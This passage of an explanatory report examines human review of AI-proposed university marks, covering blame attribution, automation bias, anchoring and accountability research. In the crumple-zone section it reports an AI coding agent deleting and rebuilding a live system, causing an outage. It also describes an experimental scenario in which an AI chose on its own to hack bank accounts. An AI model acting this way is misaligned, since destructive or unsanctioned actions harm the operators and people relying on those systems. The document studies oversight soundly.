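Elish also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician typed a certain sequence of commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed a message that it hadn't, so the technician gave the dose again. The technician had pressed the button, much as the operators at Three Mile Island had switched off the pumps. Yet the New York Times blamed a computer mistake in a headline, and the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer.

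Elish identifies three differences, the first of which is timing. The Therac-25 accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Crumple zones are more likely to form right after a well-publicised accident, when people want an explanation and the operator's actions are the only ones they know about.

The second is what the operator could perceive. The Therac-25 technician had no sign that anything was wrong except patients' complaints of pain. The operators at Three Mile Island knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. The pilots had enough information but were badly placed to act on it. It is much easier to blame someone who seems to have had a chance to intervene.

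Third, the Therac-25 did something its makers never intended. The reactor's safety system and the aircraft's computers largely behaved as designed, so people could call them sound and look for the failure elsewhere.

These suggestions come from a handful of famous accidents, most of which Elish chose because they fit her idea. She says explicitly that she is writing about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. She doesn't estimate how often crumple zones form, or deny that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her cases show that blame can fall on an operator in this way, and they give a plausible account of how. Testing whether people generally tend to blame the human requires experiments.

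### What observers do when they share out blame

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people recruited online. Participants read about a team that had made a mistake with bank loans. The team was either two people or one person and an AI system. Participants divided responsibility between the two team members on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the person the study was tracking was fully responsible.

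In the second experiment, 602 people judged somebody else's team. When the team had falsified clients' finances, participants gave the employee about 65 points for responsibility if the partner was an AI system and 51 if it was a colleague. When the team had mixed up file numbers, the scores were 65 and 54. These gaps were 0.71 and 0.60 standard deviations, fairly large for this kind of study. In the fourth experiment, half of the 601 participants judged somebody else over discriminatory lending. The gap was smaller, at 64 to 55 points, or 0.40 standard deviations. The other half imagined being the employee, and they also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI.

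Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see the AI as having less freedom to choose. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point shift in responsibility. But participants gave those ratings after assigning responsibility, so they may partly have been justifying a judgment they had already made. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, and all four concerned lending.

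A bigger difficulty in applying the result to a university is that the scale ran only between the two team members, so participants could not blame the bank that created the team or the company that built the AI. The result shows that people hold an AI's human partner more responsible than they would a human colleague in the same position, but not whether they would rather blame the employer.

Participants still assigned the AI system about a third of the responsibility. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, a preregistered study of 199 Americans acting as mock jurors, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such a share when people are told that an AI can't be held liable. Each juror read two of four stories in which generative AI had contributed to harm. In one story, an editor gave an author's manuscript to an AI system, which leaked it. The jurors divided the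 fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. They then learned that the system was not a legal person and could bear no fault, and divided the fault again.

In the first round, 36 per cent of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Suppose a juror first gives the victim 10 per cent, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15, then divides the fault again without the AI. If the company ought to answer for its own system, it should receive the AI's share, making the second division 10, 55 and 35. By that standard, fault moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent. But a juror might scale up the other three shares in proportion, which gives roughly 12, 47 and 41. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues also used a stricter measure of leakage, which counts only verdicts where the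 victim or user received more than this. They found it in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27 per cent. One juror who started from the figures above finished with 25, 30 and 45, so the company's share fell even though the AI's share was being reassigned.

The lower figure seems safer to rely on. The higher one assumes that the company should absorb everything, but in two of the four stories the researchers deliberately gave the company no part in causing the harm. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift may be due to people changing their minds. The "user" had also chosen to give the AI a task, unlike a lecturer whose employer has told him to check its output.

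### When people blame the machine

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts. When the user had asked it only to make money and it chose hacking by itself, participants gave the AI a blame rating of 73.7 out of 100 and the user 49.7. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, the ratings were 47.4 for the AI and 86.7 for the user. The standardised within-participant differences were 0.48 and 0.96, respectively.

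Studies of blame in driving also conflict. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues cite a study by Awad and others in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human driver when both had made mistakes, and another by Franklin and others in which people blamed automated drivers more. Carro and Lagnado review more studies and call the evidence mixed and dependent on context.

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure blame. Nyilasy and colleagues made people divide a fixed total, while Carro and Lagnado gave each party a separate scale, so a participant could blame both heavily. The differences between the scenarios probably matter more. In the lending experiments nobody knew which partner had made the mistake, whereas in the hacking scenario participants knew exactly what the AI had chosen to do. People may blame the human by default while the facts are unclear, then blame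 the machine once they can see that it went wrong by itself. That would fit the Therac-25, where the inquiries came before the headlines, but none of these studies tested it directly.

When Carro and Lagnado added to the story an AI developer that had skipped or ignored safety tests, participants rated the user as less responsible and the AI about the same. An appeal panel that hears only from the lecturer might therefore judge him more harshly than one that also hears from whoever bought the system.

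### The lecturer's position

Many of the conditions that Elish describes could hold for the history essay even without press coverage. The appeal has a deadline, and the quotation problem would show up only when somebody compared marks across the cohort, so the panel will probably meet before anyone knows about it. The panel would then have only a doubtful mark of 58 and a signature to consider.

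The system will also appear to have worked as designed. If the university approved it for use "subject to academic review", a wrong mark that reaches a student is by definition a failure of review. The autopilot was certified on similar terms, under which it had done its job once it gave the pilots time to take over. A policy that the lecturer "remains responsible for the final mark" resembles the rule about the pilot in command. It may be a good rule, but it makes the lecturer responsible regardless of whether he has less control than when he marked every essay himself.

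It is less clear what the lecturer could perceive. Like the Therac-25 technician, he saw nothing on his screen that suggested an error, since the mark of 58 came with a paragraph of sensible feedback. But he could have read the essay and formed his own view, if he had the time, while the technician had no independent way to measure the dose. To a panel, that makes the lecturer look more like the pilots, who had the information they needed and failed to use it.

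Panel members also differ from people who answer online surveys, because most of them have marked many scripts against a deadline. They may sympathise with the supervisor for that reason, or they may be less forgiving because they remember doing the work properly.

### Does a review step protect the institution?

The argument so far treats the crumple zone as an accident of design, but a more cynical version holds that organisations benefit from it and may know they do. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that a compulsory human review often works as a liability shield, giving the organisation "both a legal defense and a moral crumple zone". The blame falls on the person who should have stopped the output, not on the vendor whose system produced it. Their conditions for genuine oversight are much like those for meaningful oversight, except that they want the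 power to refuse built into the software itself, where most arrangements, in their view, offer only a checkbox.

The examples in their essay only partly support its argument. In December 2025 an Amazon coding agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a thirteen-hour outage. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. This is a good example of the nearest human being blamed, but the company's two-person approval rule did not cover AI agents, so there was no review step that Amazon could use as a defense. In another of their cases, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. No employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer, so the case can't show whether a reviewer would have protected the airline.

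An organisation such as a university can't easily avoid responsibility to the people it has harmed by blaming its own staff. A student who appeals a mark is complaining about the university, which issued the mark and employs the lecturer. If the university replies that the lecturer should have been more careful, it admits that its own marking was careless. American injury law works in a similar way. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer, and the court held the employer to the combined 64 per cent. A marks appeal is not an injury claim, but the reasoning carries over fairly well. Airbus and Air France similarly tried to shift blame to the pilots, and in the end the appeal court did not accept it.

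The objection is a good one when applied to the university as a whole, but it doesn't apply to the vendor, which the student has no procedure for complaining about. If the contract says that academic staff must review every mark, the vendor can answer any criticism by saying that its product only made suggestions. The review step protects the vendor more than anyone else and costs it nothing, because the university pays the reviewers.

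It also doesn't apply to the managers who chose the system, who may stay out of the appeal even if the university loses it. Suppose the panel upholds the student's complaint, a second marker gives her a 61, and the head of department tells the lecturer to take more care next time. The student is satisfied, and the university has answered for her mark. But nobody has looked at the update, and the other students who quoted at length still have marks that are too low. This is close to what Elish meant when she wrote that the crumple zone protects the technological system, and it can happen without bad faith from anyone on the panel.

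The review step also changes what the complaint is about. Without it, the university would have to defend a mark that came straight from software. A reviewer lets the university say that a qualified historian considered the essay and confirmed the 58. This is a much more persuasive defence, and it may be accurate. But if the historian spent only forty seconds on the essay, the review has directed the student's complaint at him instead of the system.

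The vendor and the managers can reply that the lecturer had the essay, the marking criteria and the power to change the number, and that an attentive historian would have noticed a good argument with a poor mark. If that is right, he was careless and bears all or much of the blame. But if attentive people in his position usually miss such errors too, the university was relying on a check that it should have known would fail.

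## Do reviewers catch the errors they sign for?

Whether the lecturer was careless depends partly on how well other attentive people do in his position. Much of the research on this comes from aviation and medicine, but in June 2026 the journal PNAS Nexus published an experiment on marking.

### A mark of 5 that should have been an 8

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 working schoolteachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of its five answers were right and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the rest, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the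 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then entered the mark they thought the work deserved.

The outcome was how far the teacher's mark was from the fair mark, whether above or below it. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off, and one who gave a 7 to an exercise that deserved an 8 would be 1 point off.

When the suggestion was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points under a colleague's name and 1.58 under the AI label, a raw difference of 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. The published figure of 22 per cent comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' county, subject, and characteristics such as age, education, experience and how generously they had marked a sample exercise beforehand. The regression estimates the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The raw difference lies well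 inside that interval, so the two figures don't conflict, but the raw difference is the simpler comparison.

When the suggested mark was too lenient, the gap was 1.93 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 if it was labelled as the AI's, with no detectable difference after adjustment. The interval for the adjusted difference (−0.63 to 0.41) is too wide to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient suggestions.

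The experiment measured average distance, so the 22 per cent doesn't mean that teachers missed 22 per cent more errors. On a 100-mark scale, 0.30 points would be three marks, the difference between the history student's 58 and the 61 she may have deserved.

Teachers' marks were far from the fair mark even when they thought a colleague had made the mistake, a less publicised result that may matter more to a university. The average gap was nearly half of the original three-point error in the harsh case and almost two-thirds in the lenient one, although anyone could have found the fair mark by counting the right answers. Some of this may have been generosity, since a teacher might feel that one right answer in five deserves a 4 for effort. No group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the suggested 5 from the teachers' ordinary habits.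 A separate trial by researchers at Queensland, Yale and Curtin includes such a group. The AEA RCT Registry lists it as in development under the title *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*.

### Why the AI's harsh mark survived

After marking, the teachers rated the supposed grader's ability, intent, fairness and sense of responsibility, and how well they understood its reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect each of these opinions accounted for. In the harsh case, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300 points, or 73 per cent, and perceived responsibility for about 47 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the opinions overlap. This suggests that teachers took a strict AI system to be competent. In the lenient case, they rated the AI lower than a colleague on all five measures, which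 led them to correct it more.

This explanation is less certain than the main result. Teachers gave their opinions after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying it. Goulas and colleagues also write that the AI label raised the grader's perceived ability in the harsh case, but elsewhere that teachers rated human graders as more able in both cases, and these claims are hard to reconcile. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade at all (−1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5), although Monash University's headline, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, presents the result as one about trust. People can apparently distrust a system in general and still leave its mark unchanged.

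The effect looked largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. A history lecturer belongs to at least two of these groups. But some of the confidence intervals overlap, so it isn't clear that these groups differ from the others.

It is also uncertain how far the result applies to a university. The teachers judged one invented case in a survey that typically took seven minutes, and no student's degree depended on the answer. The lecturer may be more careful because he is marking a real student, or less careful because he has 89 other essays to mark. His task is also harder, because an essay doesn't come with a list of right and wrong answers and may have no single fair mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports very low agreement among the human markers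 of a set of essays. In that study, giving the AI five sample scripts from across the range of human marks raised its average mark from 54 to 64, close to the human average of 66. This could happen even if the AI had learned only what marks usually look like and still couldn't tell a good essay from a bad one, and a lecturer glancing down a column of such marks would see nothing unusual.

### Automation bias and anchoring

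Psychologists divide automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, into errors of commission and errors of omission. A lecturer makes an error of commission when he approves an AI's incorrect mark of 58 even though the essay in front of him contradicts it. A tutor makes an error of omission when he fails to call a struggling student because the dashboard raised no alert.

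Anchoring occurs when a number someone has already seen pulls their later judgement towards it. It can affect even a lecturer who reads the essay properly and rejects the proposed mark. Suppose he would have given the essay 64 without seeing a number. After seeing the proposed 58, he gives it 61 and feels that he has judged it independently.

Researchers often measure this with the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance to the advice:

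weight = (final mark − initial mark) ÷ (advice − initial mark)

For the lecturer this is (61 − 64) ÷ (58 − 64), or 0.5, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that people typically move about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, and that moving halfway can be rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of their own estimate. So the lecturer isn't necessarily wrong to give weight to the 58. He would be wrong here because 58 is the wrong mark, but he can't know that from the number alone. In an ordinary sign-off procedure he never records an initial mark, so neither he nor the appeal panel can work out how far the system moved him.

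Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates on display. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but in 7 per cent of cases its wrong advice overturned a correct assessment. The expert's own first estimate counted for slightly more in the final answer than the AI's, even when time was short and the AI's influence grew. Time pressure didn't make the overturned assessments more frequent, but it made them more inaccurate.

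Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The study was a simulation with a high error rate, so it doesn't show how often radiologists are misled at work. But if a marking system was wrong less often, reviewers would have fewer reminders to be suspicious, which could make its errors harder to catch.

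Reviewers are probably even more likely to miss errors when AI marks essays. People defer more to a machine when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. Verifying an essay mark means reading the essay. The reviewer may also share the system's weaknesses. University of Cambridge (2026) reported that AI systems gave essays higher marks for length, wide vocabulary and complex sentences, which often have little to do with academic standards. A hurried human reader might also overrate a fluent essay with a thin argument.

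### Reviewers who change the wrong marks

An influential earlier review, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 required that people keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that evidence about how people behave supported none of these approaches.

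A reviewer who approves everything can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Reviewers who do use their discretion can use it badly. Green cites American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in detention. London police judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers are usually expected to understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. But in some studies explanations made people trust wrong outputs more, and automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. Green concluded that these policies create a false sense of security, and that institutions should instead have to justify a system publicly before using it.

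Most of his evidence concerned risk scores and older automation, and it predates the language models that now propose marks. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, although its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability.

A reviewer can also spoil a good mark, as Green's point about judges suggests. Universities can easily overlook this because people there tend to worry about lecturers who change too little. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be better. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and those who could consult a language model gained little from it. Their median score was 76 per cent, against 74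 per cent for those who couldn't, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

A university therefore can't measure the quality of its oversight by counting how many marks lecturers change. A lecturer who changes none may not be paying attention or may have a very accurate system, while one who changes dozens may be making the marks less accurate.

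Reviewers may also be less likely to correct errors about some people than about others. In experiments first circulated in 2021, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. Participants followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias in that sense. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the advice again made little difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They didn't find it in a later study of Dutch civil servants, conducted soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm, so it may depend on how alert people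 are to the risk of discrimination.

If university staff behave like the participants in the second experiment, a reviewer might dismiss a false misconduct flag against one student and confirm an identical flag against another who fits the reviewer's stereotype of a cheat. Anonymous marking offers some protection against this for essays, but a misconduct panel normally knows who the student is.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, like Goulas and colleagues, compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person, which is a good way to test whether the AI label itself has an effect. But it hardly matters to a student with the wrong mark whether the lecturer would have deferred as readily to a colleague.

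### When review has helped

Green acknowledges one clear exception, the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that they overrode many of the erroneous risk scores produced by the county's screening tool.

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) compared an AI system's marks on handwritten university exams with human marks and reviewed the questions where they differed by half a mark or more. In a sample of 20 papers, the review produced 19 adjudications across eight papers. Eight changed the human mark to agree with the AI's, seven overrode the AI, three arrived at a new mark and one confirmed the original. Several overrides removed credit the AI had given for keywords. Review worked well here because the reviewer could focus on the questions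 where the marks disagreed. But a human and the AI each had to mark every paper in full, so the method improves accuracy without saving marking time.

The University of Michigan's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* describes a randomised study of 354 economics students and 11 teaching assistants. Students who received feedback that the assistants prepared with AI help wrote better revisions than students who received human-only feedback. The difference was about the same as moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile. This result concerns feedback on drafts and doesn't show that the assistants would have caught a wrong mark.

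There is also some evidence that professionals don't simply copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had adopted a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't.

In the exam and clinic cases, someone had done the underlying work. A person had fully marked the exam papers, and the doctors saw their own patients. This may be why the reviewers in those cases did better than the radiologists, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways oversight can be effective. The person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or rely on it so appropriately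 that the two together outperform either alone. The exam review probably came closest to the third, since it corrected both human and AI errors.

### What a three-minute check can do

The cost of doing the work twice is easiest to see in an example with invented figures. A university has 1,000 essays (N), and 5 per cent of the marks its AI system proposes are seriously wrong (e). A lecturer needs 20 minutes to mark an essay from scratch and 3 minutes to check a proposed mark. If reviewers catch a share d of the serious errors and correct them properly, the number left is:

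remaining errors = N × e × (1 − d)

The system starts with 50 serious errors. Marking everything by hand would take 333 hours and checking takes 50, so the university saves 283 hours.

| Share of errors caught (d) | Serious errors left | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 283 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 283 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 283 |

The lowest value is close to how the least experienced radiologists performed when the suggestion was wrong, and the middle value is slightly better than how the most experienced performed in the same situation. The highest is close to how all of them performed when the suggestion was correct. Nobody knows which value would apply to history essays.

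The hours saved are the same in every row. A finance office can see them in the workload plan, but the remaining errors are found only if someone appeals, and students whose marks are too high won't appeal. The university could therefore cut checking time again next year and see only the additional hours saved.

In practice, d will depend on the time allowed. A 2,000-word essay takes roughly eight minutes to read, so a lecturer with three minutes can't have read it all. Suppose the three-minute check catches 20 per cent of the errors, and catching 80 per cent takes 15 minutes per essay. The longer check would use 250 hours and save only 83. It would correct 30 more marks than the shorter check but take 200 more hours, or 6 hours and 40 minutes per additional correction. A university might reasonably decide against the longer check for a first-year exercise and insist on it for a dissertation.

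If lecturers working alone would have given seriously wrong marks to 3 per cent of the essays, they would have made 30 errors. AI marking with human review leaves fewer only if reviewers catch more than 40 per cent of the AI's mistakes. A university that hasn't estimated the error rates of both methods can't say whether its students are better or worse off.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never change a correct mark to a wrong one. If they did this to just 2 per cent of the 950 correct marks, they would add 19 errors. With d at 0.5, the total would then be 44, hardly better than the 50 that the system produced without review.

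Conscientious reviewers may redo the whole job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks on university tests. They had 41 answers to each of two exercises, which left about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but found they couldn't finish. "You still had to read everything," one complained. Many felt frustrated, and some felt useless. Participants later suggested concentrating on a subset, such as very high and very low marks or students who had narrowly failed. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors either approach caught. Checking only such a subset could easily miss a uniform penalty for long quotations, like the one that produced the 58.

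If the lecturer re-marks all 1,000 essays, he spends the original 333 hours plus the time needed to compare the marks, so the system saves him no time. Matthias saw this problem with expert verification. If the lecturer keeps to three minutes per essay, he will probably miss many of the errors, as most of his colleagues would. Whoever set that allowance then bears much of the responsibility for the errors he misses. The lecturer has a weaker excuse if he had twenty minutes for an essay and spent forty seconds on it.

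## Does making reviewers answerable improve their checking?

A lecturer who spends forty seconds on an essay might take longer if he expected to be questioned about the mark. Sign-off rules usually rely on this assumption, naming the person who will answer for the result in the hope that he will check it more carefully. Psychologists tested the idea long before AI could mark essays and found that it holds only under fairly narrow conditions.

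### When accountability makes people think harder

Accountability can reduce a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, according to Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*. In their standard 1999 review of the experiments, they found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before forming an opinion, did not know what their audience thought, and expected questions about how they had reached the decision. It also helped if the audience seemed well informed and had a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

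An earlier experiment, reported in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), helps explain why these conditions matter. The results supported three predictions. The first was that people who know their audience's views will save effort by agreeing with them. The second was that people who don't know those views will think in a more complex and self-critical way, because they have to anticipate objections from several directions. The third was that people who have already committed themselves to a position will put their effort into defending it.

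A typical marking procedure meets the conditions rather badly. The lecturer knows in advance that he will be responsible for the 58, but he probably also knows that his department chose the system and wants the marks by Friday, so agreeing with the system is the easy way to satisfy the people he answers to most often. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, argues more generally that real audiences, such as managers, are seldom unknown. An appeal panel may be harder to predict, but the lecturer meets it only after he has signed, when he has a mark to defend. If appeals are rare, he may hardly think about the panel while he is marking.

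### Answering for the method or for the result

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) discusses the difference between judging people by their results and judging them by how they reached those results. Under outcome accountability, the panel would have a second marker read the history essay and make the lecturer answer for any difference between the two marks. Under process accountability, it would ask whether he had read the essay, when he first looked at the proposed mark and how he had applied the criteria. A careless lecturer could pass the outcome test by signing a 58 that happened to be right, and a careful one could fail it because his colleagues rejected his mark.

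*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) cites two studies from the mid-1990s in which people performed better when they had to answer for their process, but not when they had to answer for the outcome. In marking, outcome accountability could discourage checking. If a lecturer is judged on whether their mark matches the second marker's, and both can see the AI's mark of 58, the lecturer's safest choice is to leave it unchanged.

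Process accountability has not always produced better results since then. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, people held accountable for the accuracy of their forecasts did better than those held accountable for their method. But forecasters find out whether they were right, and a lecturer rarely does unless a student appeals. Process accountability also tempts people to follow the procedure without doing the work it is meant to ensure. A lecturer who knows that the panel will see how long he had the script open can leave it open without reading it.

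### Tests with automated advice

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Students monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid that occasionally missed an event or recommended the wrong action. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, checked the aid more and made fewer errors than those who did not have to justify anything.

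The students' checking left plenty of room for improvement. In a related experiment that Skitka described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, students doing the same kind of task with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew that their gauges were always right. On average they thought the aid was less reliable than it was, so overestimating its reliability can't fully explain their errors.

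Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found a similar benefit among 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students made more identification errors when the aid was 60 per cent reliable than when it was 80 per cent reliable, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable.

The same effect has been harder to show in professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make pilots of highly automated aircraft feel accountable during simulated flights, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of the experimental condition, checked the automation more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable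 in the first place.

In a test that closely resembles university admissions, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, most of them students, to choose five of ten job applicants for each of two posts, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The researchers had planted three errors in each set of ratings. They told one group that data protection law required its members to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group checked no more than the control group, as measured by computer logs, and did not choose better applicants.

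The theory does not easily explain this result, because the participants knew before deciding that they would face questions about their reasoning. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people may need to feel responsible for the process, and the instructions also stressed responsibility for the decision itself. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. On a five-point scale, the responsible group agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64), although the logs showed no significant difference in checking. Universities that ask lecturers whether they take sign-off seriously may get equally misleading answers.

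Warning another group that such systems make errors had somewhat more effect. In the first task, those participants opened an average of about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group, but they did not choose better applicants either.

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, July 2026) tested 96 physicians with advice from a newer AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw the model's diagnosis, and could then revise their own if the two differed. Physicians with full responsibility got 59.6 per cent of the cases right, almost the same as the control group's 59.2 per cent. Those who shared responsibility equally got 49.6 per cent, though this difference could be due to chance. The best result, 71.7 per cent, came from physicians whom the system reminded of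 their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

The gain of 12.5 percentage points needs to be replicated, because each group had only 24 physicians. It also doesn't show that the reminders helped physicians catch the AI's errors. Physicians who received them agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, but Liu and Wu do not separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. The reminders also depended on every physician recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, a step missing from an ordinary sign-off procedure.

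Reviewers may also fail to catch errors even when they have good reason to try. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment by Valerio Capraro and others in which access to AI advice cut accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent, and financial incentives barely helped. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, is testing the effect of accountability for AI errors, but its researchers do not expect to finish until December 2027.

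### Restricting the reviewer's choices

A university that can't rely on careful checking might try to limit the damage a reviewer can do, for example by letting lecturers change the AI's mark only within a narrow range. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how such restrictions affect an overseer's sense of responsibility.

In one experiment, 274 people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone through ten simulated emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six available to one group and greyed out some of them for the others, leaving four, two or one. In the first nine emergencies, the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash.

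Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six (p = .01 for each comparison). They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and that they understood it less well. The other three groups did not differ significantly. In the first nine emergencies, participants whose only available button was the right one were more accurate than the other groups, but cutting six options to two produced no detectable gain. Faas and colleagues do not give group averages, so it is hard to judge how much the restriction reduced participants' sense of responsibility. Participants who felt less responsible did not hold the AI's developer more responsible, so it seems that some of the responsibility was not assigned to anyone.

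Faas and colleagues see a dilemma in restricting an overseer's choices, which can make a system safer but can also weaken the responsibility that was the reason for having an overseer. In their experiment, both effects appeared only when the overseer had no real choice left. They find this encouraging, because designers might be able to remove bad options without making people feel less responsible. But they worry that designers will leave people with pseudo-choices, and they question whether the law should require human oversight where performance improves only once the human has nothing left to decide.

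In the tenth emergency, nobody could have prevented the crash, yet people with several useless options felt more responsible for it than people with one. Similarly, if the marking software lets the lecturer choose only marks from 56 to 60 and the essay deserves a 61, he may feel that the error is his because he picked the mark, even though every mark available was wrong. Observers also tend to hold an AI's human partner responsible when they don't know who made the mistake.

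The participants were not professional overseers, and no real drone crashed. The experiment also did not test the assumption behind sign-off rules that people who feel more responsible check more carefully. The group that Kupfer and colleagues made responsible said they had checked more carefully, but the logs did not confirm this.

### How reviewers protect themselves

People who expect blame may try to avoid it in ways that don't improve their decisions. Suppose the marking form asks for a written reason only when the lecturer changes a mark. Leaving the 58 takes no effort, and if it proves wrong he can blame the system. If he raises it to 64 and the panel disagrees, he has to defend the change alone. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who report to others may expect those people to value an algorithm's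 advice for its objectivity. They add that accountability could also make managers examine the algorithm's imperfections more critically. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff, accountability sometimes led people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate.

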